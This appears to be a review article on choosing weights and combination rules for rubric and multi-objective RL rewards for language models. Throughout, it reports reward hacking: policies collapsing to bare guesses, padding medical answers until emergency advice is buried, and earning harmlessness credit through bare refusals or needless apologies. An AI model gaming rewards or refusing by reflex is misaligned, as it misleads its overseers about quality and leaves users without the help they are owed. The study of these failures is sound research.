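Most of the runs didn't include the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and adding it didn't solve the problem in these tests. When Li and colleagues added the penalty to the equal-weight reward at a strength of 0.01, the Qwen models still collapsed. At a strength of 1, the models hardly learned anything. Strengths between these might have worked better.

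Adjusting the weight during training also failed. In a method similar to the one in *Safe RLHF*, training required at least half the answers to earn the extra reward for being short, and adjusted the weight to achieve this. Once enough answers were short, the weight fell to zero within about 20 updates, and the models then trained on correctness alone. They still ended up writing bare guesses, probably because by then they produced too few worked solutions for training to reinforce. This test is harsher than the one in *Safe RLHF*, since it sets a minimum for a trivial feature instead of a maximum for harm. The result suggests that the starting weight matters, because a weight that is briefly too high can do lasting damage.

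### What makes a model sensitive to its weights

The size of the weight change doesn't explain the difference between these results. When Yu and colleagues moved a weight from one end of its range to the other, their 8B model's average score changed by about a point, but when Li and colleagues raised the brevity weight from 0 to 0.1, their 4B model lost two-thirds of its problem-solving ability.

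The main difference seems to be whether the policy can easily satisfy one item while doing badly on the others. A boxed guess is short whatever the question, and writing one takes no skill. There is no equally easy way to satisfy a rubric of ten criteria about a particular request. During training, the policy also has to produce answers that do well on both items, and often enough for the update to reinforce them. It isn't enough for such answers to exist, because short correct solutions were available and the models stopped producing them.

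The effect of a given weight depends on how hard the other objective is for the model, so the same weights can work well for one model and badly for another. Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both saw larger effects in a smaller model. A developer therefore can't safely copy a weight from a published recipe without testing it again.

Where no shortcut exists, weights matter mainly near zero. Huang and colleagues' model became much safer with a penalty of 0.1 than with none, and removing part of the reward changed Loye and colleagues' agents more than taking its weight from a different source. Including the item had a clear effect in both cases, but there is little evidence about the effect of its exact weight.

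Helpfulness and harmlessness could fall into either group. On most requests, a good answer is both helpful and harmless, so a moderate change in the weights should have little effect. But a bare refusal takes no skill and earns full marks for harmlessness on any prompt, which makes it the safety equivalent of a bare guess. Anthropic's early policies learned a similar shortcut and recommended therapy to anyone who sounded unhappy. Helpfulness is usually scored on a scale, so its scores will vary within a group of responses more often than right-or-wrong verdicts do. This should make a small safety weight less dangerous than a small brevity weight, but none of the four 2026 experiments tested that directly.

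Developers can check for shortcuts to a high reward before they choose weights. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each reward alone for 300 updates, then measured how far it had moved from the original. Per token, the copies trained on the easy rewards moved about 3 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. A developer could run the same test with a safety score and read the model's answers. If the model gives the same polite refusal to every question, even a low safety weight needs careful testing.

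## Training experiments that change how criteria are combined

Most of the training experiments so far changed the weights but still added up the weighted scores. Designers can also change the rule that combines the scores, as OpenAI did when it multiplied helpfulness by safety. In 2026, several teams tested such changes on rubrics by training the same models on the same criteria under different rules.

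### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has the most thorough comparison. It trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on medical questions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric of about 30 criteria, one criterion at a time, and the reward was the usual weighted sum of the results.

The researchers measured the results in two ways, both using HealthBench conversations. *Coverage* is the score on the criteria that physicians wrote for each particular conversation. The training rubrics were different but of the same kind, so coverage measures how well a policy has learned to satisfy long lists of criteria. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians. The researchers used these criteria, which they kept out of training, to judge whether the answer gets the decision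 right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both measures.

Training on the sum raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

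The size of the fall depends on the judge. It was 8.2 points instead of 28.1 with a judge from the same family as the training judge, and 19.3 with a third judge, GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect). Scores fell with all three judges. Two of them also compared answers without a rubric and preferred the untrained model's in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

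### New weights and new rules

The researchers then retrained the 4B model with one change at a time. Each trained row in the table averages three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
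| Groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

The new weighting scheme tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave zero weight to duplicates and to criteria about formatting, and penalised needless tests. Neither this scheme nor forcing the model to write shorter answers made a real difference.

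Changing how the criteria were combined did recover some of the 28.1 points lost. In the fifth row, the researchers kept every criterion word for word but sorted the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earned a group's combined weight only if it met all of that group's criteria. In an emergency, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, ordering tests and deciding where the patient should go. This grouping recovered 8.9 points. Letting the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7.

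The last row is the researchers' own method, ProRubric, in which a language model rewrites each group as a short description ending in a *failure clause*. This clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which a response gets no credit for that group. In medicine, ProRubric did only slightly better than grouping the original criteria. The 8B model showed the same pattern. Its appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 after training on the sum, compared with 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with whole-list scoring.

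The researchers tried only one alternative set of weights, and it was fairly mild, so the results don't establish that weights are unimportant here. Critical criteria made up 13.5% of the list. If all criteria started with equal weights and the categories didn't overlap, tripling the weight of the critical ones raised their share of the positive weight to about 38%, so most of the reward still came from the other criteria.

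### The incentive under each rule

A sum allows *compensation*, meaning that a high score on one item makes up for failure on another. Let $p_i$ be the policy's chance of meeting criterion $i$, and let $W$ be the total weight. The expected reward under a sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{w_1 p_1 + \dots + w_K p_K}{W}$$

so a small increase in $p_i$ raises the reward at a rate of $w_i / W$. That rate is fixed. It doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or on whether the answer gets anything else right. A policy that can't reliably tell which babies need a hospital can earn the same points by reminding parents about fluids, which it already knows how to do.

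Now suppose an answer must meet every criterion in group $k$ to earn the group's weight, $\tilde w_k$. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the group contributes $\tilde w_k / W$ times the product of their chances. The rate for criterion $i$ is then

$$\frac{\tilde w_k}{W} \prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Each criterion now counts in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds.

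For example, suppose a rubric is a single group of three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets them at the rates in the second column.

| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Rate under a sum | Rate under a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Asks the baby's age | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Recommends fluids | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |

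Under the sum, recommending fluids in every answer instead of 60% of them raises the expected reward by 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.13. Raising the chance of emergency advice from 0.2 to 0.6 also adds 0.13, but is probably much harder to learn. Under the conjunction, the fluids improvement adds 0.04 and the emergency advice improvement adds 0.12.

At this moment, a weighted sum with weights in the proportions 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10 would give the policy the same incentives as the conjunction. Unlike fixed weights, though, the conjunction's rates change as the policy learns. If emergency advice rises to 0.9, the rates become 0.30 for emergency advice, 0.54 for asking the age and 0.45 for fluids, so asking the age now has the largest effect on the reward. A conjunction can therefore be seen as a way of setting weights that keeps adjusting them towards whatever the policy does worst within a group.

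Before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to test which changes each reward would encourage. When the criteria were summed, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. When the original criteria were grouped, the same edit lowered it by 0.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 with groups, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping therefore seems to have worked mainly by removing the reward for mentioning items without discussing them.

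The derivation also doesn't explain every row of the table. Whole-list scoring is not a strict conjunction, and a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, almost the same as all-or-nothing credit. The better rules share only one feature, which is that no criterion earns points by itself. Strict rules can also leave GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers.

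### Where the new rules fell short

None of the rules in the table restored the medical model's original appropriateness of 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material can still earn points, and its answers remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Adding a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought ProRubric to 53.6, but mostly by preventing the model from changing.

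Ordinary training on example answers did much better. The researchers took a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and trained the 4B model to imitate them. Its appropriateness reached 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. The model lost 5.7 points on a test of medical exam questions, but its results show that a model can have both high coverage and appropriate answers. They also show that the damage came from letting a policy search for new ways to raise the score, rather than from selecting answers by rubric score.

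The researchers also trained models in three other fields. They compared the fields using four general criteria, which cover whether an answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Field | Change after training on the sum | Change after training with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
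| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

On science tasks, grouping the original criteria or scoring the whole list recovered at most 3.2 points, so rewriting the criteria mattered as well as the rule for combining them. Science criteria often required a real derivation, so a policy can't satisfy them just by mentioning a term. On writing tasks, adding up the criteria improved the answers, so this method isn't always harmful, though the researchers don't know why it helped.

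The science result also depends on how the judge weighs completeness against focus. Two judges compared answers with the same instructions and no rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in about 1% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored them despite the extra length. The score in the table also depends on a choice of weights, because it counts the four criteria equally. Most of the fall in science came from the criterion on unhelpful and repeated material. Someone who cared less about padding could give that criterion a lower weight, which would make the fall smaller but probably not eliminate it, because the trained answers also adapted less to the user and were hardly any better at addressing the main request.

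### Missing criteria

A rival explanation is that the problem lies in the rubrics rather than in adding up the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues had reported a similar reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model a few months earlier, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Three leading models compared its medical answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when not given it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

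Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics focus too much on what an answer should include and too little on what it should avoid. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The imbalance is understandable, since a rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer but can't foresee every way it could be bloated or subtly false. During training, the model satisfied more of the criteria for including something (from 27.6% to 42.5%) and slightly fewer of those for being correct or leaving something out (from 51.6% to 49.6%).

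This evidence is correlational, as the researchers say. They trained once per setting and left for later the obvious experiments, such as reweighting the two kinds of criteria or adding more penalties.

Some of those experiments appear in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and they support both explanations. Missing criteria can't account for the 8.9 points that grouping recovered, because grouping left every criterion unchanged. The sum can't be the whole problem either. The researchers kept the sum but added one criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness was then 34.2 instead of 26.0, nearly as large a gain as grouping gave.

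The added criterion had a large weight, equal to the rubric's total weight divided by the number of groups ProRubric would have used. With four groups, it made up a fifth of the new total. The researchers leave it out of ProRubric because it is almost the same as the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason when comparing methods, but a developer who wants focused answers has no reason to leave it out.

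With the criterion added, ProRubric reached 43.1, a gain of 17.1 points over the plain sum. The two changes had gained 8.2 and 10.8 points separately, so their effects nearly add up, which suggests that they fix two different faults. This may also explain why the new weights failed. If hardly any criterion rewards a focused answer, a larger weight has little to act on, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes.

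Judges' mistakes are a third cause. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often all three reference judges rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%, and overall quality declined about half as much.

The judge's most common mistake, about a third of the total, was passing a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only one. Grouping combines short criteria into longer ones of this kind, so a grouped criterion is strict only if the judge checks every requirement.

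### Criteria that depend on one another

Some criteria make sense only if another is met. An answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false, and it doesn't need a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum but discount a criterion when the ones it depends on fail.

A language model first marks the dependencies in each rubric as weak, strong or absolute. If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score of $p_i$ between 0 and 1, the adjusted score is

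$$q_i = p_i \prod_j \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $j$ runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives when criterion $j$ fails completely. The researchers set it to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for absolute ones. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence, which depends strongly on factual accuracy, where it scores 0.3. The multiplier is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so the 0.9 counts as 0.40.

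The researchers trained two models three times with each rule and averaged the scores on medical, writing and legal tasks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a required criterion fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Discounted credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

In blind comparisons, people preferred answers produced with the discounted version over those produced with the sum 72.9% of the time, excluding ties. However, they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

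Strict gating did worse than the plain sum, which complicates the case for conjunctions. When a judge wrongly fails an answer on one criterion, strict gating also removes the credit for every criterion that depends on that one. On hand-labelled cases, strict gating kept only 23% of the credit an answer deserved, compared with 65% for the discounted rule.

The wording of the criteria mattered here too. When Lv and colleagues wrote each dependency into the criterion itself and went back to a plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2. Discounting raised it to 73.3, so better wording alone gave more than half of that improvement.

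### Scoring the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues had also found, in 2025 training runs, that whole-list scoring beat a fixed sum. Their other tests suggest that the importance labels mattered less than the criteria. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. In a separate comparison, models trained on whole-list scores reached 35.9% when the language model that wrote the rubrics was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it wasn't.

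The official HealthBench score is a weighted sum, but policies trained with whole-list scoring did better on it than policies trained on a sum, both in this work and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Training with Lv and colleagues' discounted rule also led to a higher score, 61.5 compared with 55.2 for training on the sum, when GPT-4.1 judged the answers by the official method. A sum can therefore be a reasonable definition of a good answer and still be a poor reward for teaching a model to write one. A developer could publish a weighted sum as the standard, test models against it, and train them on a different reward.

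The success of whole-list scoring is awkward for anyone who wants a public definition, since it leaves no weights to publish.

### Weights that change during training

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep the weights visible but let them move. For each group of answers, their method estimates how well the better answers already satisfy each criterion, as a share $P_k$ of the maximum score. It then sets new weights in proportion to

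$$w_k (1 - P_k)^2$$

so that training concentrates on whatever is still weak. (The formula also has a small constant that keeps the weights from reaching zero.)

The researchers trained three models and tested each on six benchmarks. The table shows the averages.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest criterion score emphasised | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Veto when a firm rule fails | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
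| Sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum, weights from GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Moving weights, starting equal | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |
| Moving weights, starting from GPT-4o's | 45.3 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Using GPT-4o's weights instead of equal weights changed the average score by less than a point. Letting the weights vary raised the average 1.4 to 2.5 points above the better of those two weighted sums. The two strictest rules did worst, as in Lv and colleagues' results. These benchmarks mostly measure general quality, so they could miss the kind of damage that the physicians' criteria revealed.

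When Huang and colleagues kept updating the weights during training, the 7B model averaged 48.6 on the four general benchmarks. When they calculated the new weights once and then froze them, it averaged 46.0, no better than with equal weights. The starting weights had little lasting influence. Runs that started with equal weights and with GPT-4o's weights ended with very similar distributions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical proportions.

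The method recalculates the weights for every group of answers, which weakens the claim that a rubric with fixed weights gives a stable definition of a good answer. Suppose a designer gives a correct dose ten times the weight of a friendly tone. If the better answers score 90% on the dose and 40% on tone, the new weights are proportional to 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 and 1 × 0.6² = 0.36, so tone counts more than three times as much as the dose. If tone later reaches 90%, the ratio returns to ten to one. An answer's reward therefore also depends on which other answers the policy wrote for that group. An outsider could learn little from a published list of weights about which answer training favoured at a given point.

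A designer could reply that the goal has stayed the same and only the teaching has changed, as when a tutor spends more time on a student's weakest subject. That is possible if the weights are the slopes of a fixed utility function, as in the discussion of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Apart from rescaling, the function here is

$$U = -\frac{1}{3} \sum_k w_k (1 - P_k)^3$$

which penalises the cube of each criterion's shortfall. A developer could publish this function as the fixed definition. But it describes how a policy performs across many answers, not how good any single answer is. It also commits the developer to treating a large shortfall in friendliness as worse than a small shortfall in getting doses right, which is a strange position for a hospital. The exponent is another number that the researchers chose.

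Changing the weights can't help with a criterion that every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, because GRPO compares answers only within the group. *RuACT* (2026) reports that in one medical training run with Qwen3-4B, 35.7% of the checks were on criteria that every answer in the group passed and 25.2% were on criteria that every answer failed. An adaptive weighting method raised the average score on four benchmarks only from 56.5 to 57.3.

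RuACT reached 59.1 by changing more than the weights. When no answer meets a criterion, it shows the criterion to a copy of the model and trains the policy to imitate that copy. This works because the model often has the ability already. In a test on 100 criteria that the untrained model had failed in every answer, putting the criterion in the prompt raised the model's success rate from about 1% to 91%. When every answer meets a criterion, a language model splits it into finer ones that only some of the answers meet, and these take half of the original criterion's weight. An answer that met the whole rubric at the start of training could therefore lose points later for missing a requirement added during training.

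## Evidence and arguments for justifying a set of weights

Training experiments can show how a set of weights affects a model, but someone has to decide what counts as a good result before the experiments can show whether the weights produce one. A developer who has to explain why safety has a weight of 0.3 therefore needs an argument besides the experimental results.

### Defining one's own target

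The simplest argument is that the weights of a composite are a matter of choice, and the developer has chosen them. If an exam board announces that spelling counts for a tenth of the marks, critics can call this unwise but not inaccurate. A company that publishes its weights also lets customers compare them with a rival's. OpenAI takes a similar approach to behaviour in general. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave.

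The scoring instructions in *Pragma-VL* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, allow five pairs of weights, depending on how risky the request is. A completely harmless request gets a weight of 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.0 on harmlessness. A mostly harmless one gets 0.7 and 0.3, and a grey area with a real dilemma gets 0.5 and 0.5. Riskier requests get either 0.3 and 0.7 or 0.0 and 1.0. The instructions also give a refusal without an explanation a harmlessness score of 0.

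That last rule makes sense in training because it removes an easy reward. But most people would call a bare refusal harmless, though useless. People take "helpful" and "harmless" in their ordinary senses, as a parent would when reading that a chatbot scores well on harmlessness. OpenAI seems to accept that the ordinary sense matters. When Yuan and colleagues had people review answers for safety, they withheld the company's policy so that the verdicts would reflect general public perceptions.

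A developer can reply by renaming the total score "compliance with our policy" and testing separately whether people find the answers harmless. This works, but it means the developer's right to choose a target doesn't justify advertising a high score as harmlessness.

Leaving the weights unstated doesn't avoid the choice either. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave language-model judges exact scores on five criteria for pairs of answers. They told the judges to name no winner when each answer was better on at least one criterion, and not to infer weights or count criteria. Six judges running without extended reasoning still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In the 577 cases where a judge picked the same answer whichever order the two came in, it always picked the one that won on more criteria, in effect weighting the criteria equally.

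Judges that reasoned first broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. They did worse with actual text and a rubric that didn't specify the trade-offs. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol's answers left out an extra assumption that the verdict depended on.

### Fitting weights to overall judgments

A developer can instead ask people which of two answers is better overall and look for the weights that best predict their choices. The weights are then estimates, and testing them on new comparisons can show that they are wrong. NVIDIA did a version of this when it searched for weights on a public benchmark.

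But the estimates depend on what the labels mean. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained reward models on Anthropic's early comparisons, some labelled for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

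| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The three models fitted human judgments of different things. The combined model had no information about which instruction lay behind each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this kind of missing information *hidden context*. The annotator's identity is another example, since developers usually pool comparisons from many people who want different things.

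They prove that pooling imposes a voting rule. If the reward model can represent any scoring of the answers, and it has unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their *Borda count*:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. An answer's rank therefore depends on which other answers are in the set.

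Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the thorough painkiller answer A to the cautious answer B. With only these two answers, A gets the higher reward. Adding C, a clumsier version of B, can reverse this. Suppose the 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B now gets the higher reward even though no annotator has changed their mind about A and B. A developer who fitted a safety weight to these labels could get a larger one just because the policy had written more cautious answers.

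Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units per user, but the majority prefers answers without the information, so the reward model learns to favor those answers.

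Even with pooling, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average benefit if the differences between annotators act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. But the researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. A developer can reward the low end of the range, which penalises answers that look good by one standard and terrible by another. In one version, this cut the preference for jailbroken answers to 13.4%, with agreement about helpfulness at 66.2%. The developer must also choose how low in the range to go. The researchers used the score that an answer has only a 1% chance of falling below, and a less cautious choice would penalise disagreement less.

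### When a fitted reward overrules everyone

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. They show that the standard way of fitting such a reward can violate *Pareto optimality*, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. The same method can also violate *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the reward to match the majority's preference on every pair of answers whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking that a weighted sum can express.

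Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles as the voters. In their version, an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another can still get the higher reward. They explain the failure with a small example, to which the numbers here are an addition. One voter gives two features weights of 0.5 and 1, and there are three answers:

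| Answer | Features | Voter's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0, 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.005 |

The voter slightly prefers c to b. Suppose the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1. The procedure's best fit then separates a widely from b and c by putting nearly all the weight on the first feature. As a result, c scores about −0.01, below b. The cap on the size of the weights causes this error, but disagreement between several voters has a similar effect even without a cap, because large weights fit disputed pairs badly.

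More flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks, can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy guarantee Pareto optimality, but not majority consistency, by assuming that comparisons are spread evenly in every direction. Ge and colleagues design a different voting rule that satisfies both conditions.

These proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports violations in real preference data, and its fitting method reduced the total by 16.12% on one dataset. That total counts violations of both unanimous and majority preferences, so it can't be used to work out how often a reward contradicts a preference that everyone shares.

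A designer who sets weights by hand can make them all positive. An answer that is worse on every item then always gets a lower total, as long as the item scores are right. Fitting weights to human choices can lose this guarantee, so developers who do this should check for it afterwards.

### Expert judgment

There is a good case for letting experts set the weights in medicine, because physicians, unlike most designers, know which omissions kill people and which merely annoy them. HealthBench took this approach by having physicians assign points to its criteria, although Yang and colleagues note that expert weights are costly and hard to produce on a large scale.

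Knowing the consequences doesn't settle how to trade them off. A pharmacist can estimate how many patients a missing warning would harm, but whether preventing one such case justifies giving ten thousand other people a longer, more worrying answer depends partly on what those people want.

Experts' weights would carry more authority if the experts agreed about them, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The agreement figures for HealthBench cover whether an answer meets a criterion, not how important the criterion is. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), ten professionals for each theme ranked facts about a user by their relevance to giving safe advice, and the researchers pooled the rankings by Borda count. This method produces a ranking even when the professionals disagree badly, so the result isn't evidence of consensus. The professionals also ranked facts about a user rather than criteria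 for an answer.

*Are We Aligned?* (2025) reports a study in which 516 American adults, 140 AI practitioners and a number of language models chose the five most important of 12 values for responsible AI. One group of models chose exactly the practitioners' top five, which were fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The models' choices were less like those of the general sample. Choosing values from an abstract list is very different from weighting a rubric, but the result suggests that developers who let a language model write the weights risk getting the priorities of people who work on AI.

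A sensible approach would have experts describe what happens when an item gets better or worse, and let the people affected decide how much each change is worth.

### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to give the public a direct role in shaping a chatbot's behaviour. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who had some familiarity with generative AI and were chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used Polis, an online platform, to submit 1,127 short statements about how the chatbot should behave and to cast 38,252 votes to agree, disagree or pass on statements.

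Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't meet. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree:

$$GAC(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.475, while one with 86% support in both scores 0.74. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

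They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices helped train a preference model, which supplied the reward.

The public supplied principles but no weights. The researchers considered using better-supported principles more often in training, but decided against it. Merging duplicates also meant that an idea many people proposed counted no more than one from a single person. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't address how to trade off conflicting principles and left this to the model.

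The developers set the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as a number. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that an early model answered "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses, because too large a share of its training data was harmlessness data. The team reduced the weight on that data, guided by human evaluations, and Anthropic says the right weighting mattered "a lot more than we anticipated".

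The team compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. The first showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, but people who chatted with both found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The weight the developers chose seems to have changed ordinary conversation more than the public's principles did, though this comparison is loose because there are no figures for the weight's effect.

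*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support partly answers this objection, because a statement scores low if either group rejects it. But this protects a minority only if Polis identifies it as a group, and here Polis found just two groups in the whole sample.

Requiring consensus also removes the hardest questions. The rejected statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. A developer needs guidance on weights precisely where people disagree like this.

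OpenAI has also consulted the public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it compared the views of over 1,000 people with its Model Spec, found that they largely agreed with it, and changed some of the text. It later published ratings from this work in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). About 1,000 participants from 19 countries rated criteria for answers to sensitive questions, from −10 for something an answer should avoid to 10 for something it should do. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria.

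This is close to asking the public for weights, but OpenAI still chose the formula that turned ratings into a score. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one person writes a criterion and gives it 8, while 16 people rate another criterion and give it an average of 5, the weights are 8 × 1 = 8 and 5 × 2 = 10. For the same ratings, using the average alone would give weights of 8 and 5, so the lone participant's criterion would count for more. Using a square root instead of a fourth root would give 8 and 20.

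OpenAI also made a simpler version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per question, all weighted equally. In a follow-up study, people ranked new answers to 140 of the questions. The full version put pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking 75% of the time, and the simple version did so 76% of the time. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. For these answers, a short list with equal weights did as well as a long list with elaborate weights. The answers to each question were all versions of one popular answer, though, so this was an easy test for equal weights.

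Both versions predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. People disagree about these questions, so no single set of weights can match everyone's choices.

### Questions about trade-offs

Asking people how important safety is can't settle its weight, because the question has no definite answer. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa warn against reading a weight as a measure of general importance, because the right weight depends on how far each item can vary. For example, safety may matter more than anything else when some answers could kill the user, but it hardly matters when every available answer is safe.

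*Swing weighting* asks people to judge how much it matters to move each item across its realistic range. The developer describes the worst and best realistic levels of each item, then asks people to imagine an answer at the worst level on every item. They choose the item they would most like to move from worst to best, give that swing 100 points, and score the other swings relative to it. Dividing each item's points by the length of its range gives the weight for its raw score.

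For the painkiller question, suppose helpfulness runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and safety from 0.4 to 0.9. A panel gives the safety swing 100 points and the helpfulness swing 60. Each unit of safety is then worth 100/0.5 = 200 points, and each unit of helpfulness 60/0.4 = 150. The weights are therefore 200/350 = 0.57 for safety and 150/350 = 0.43 for helpfulness.

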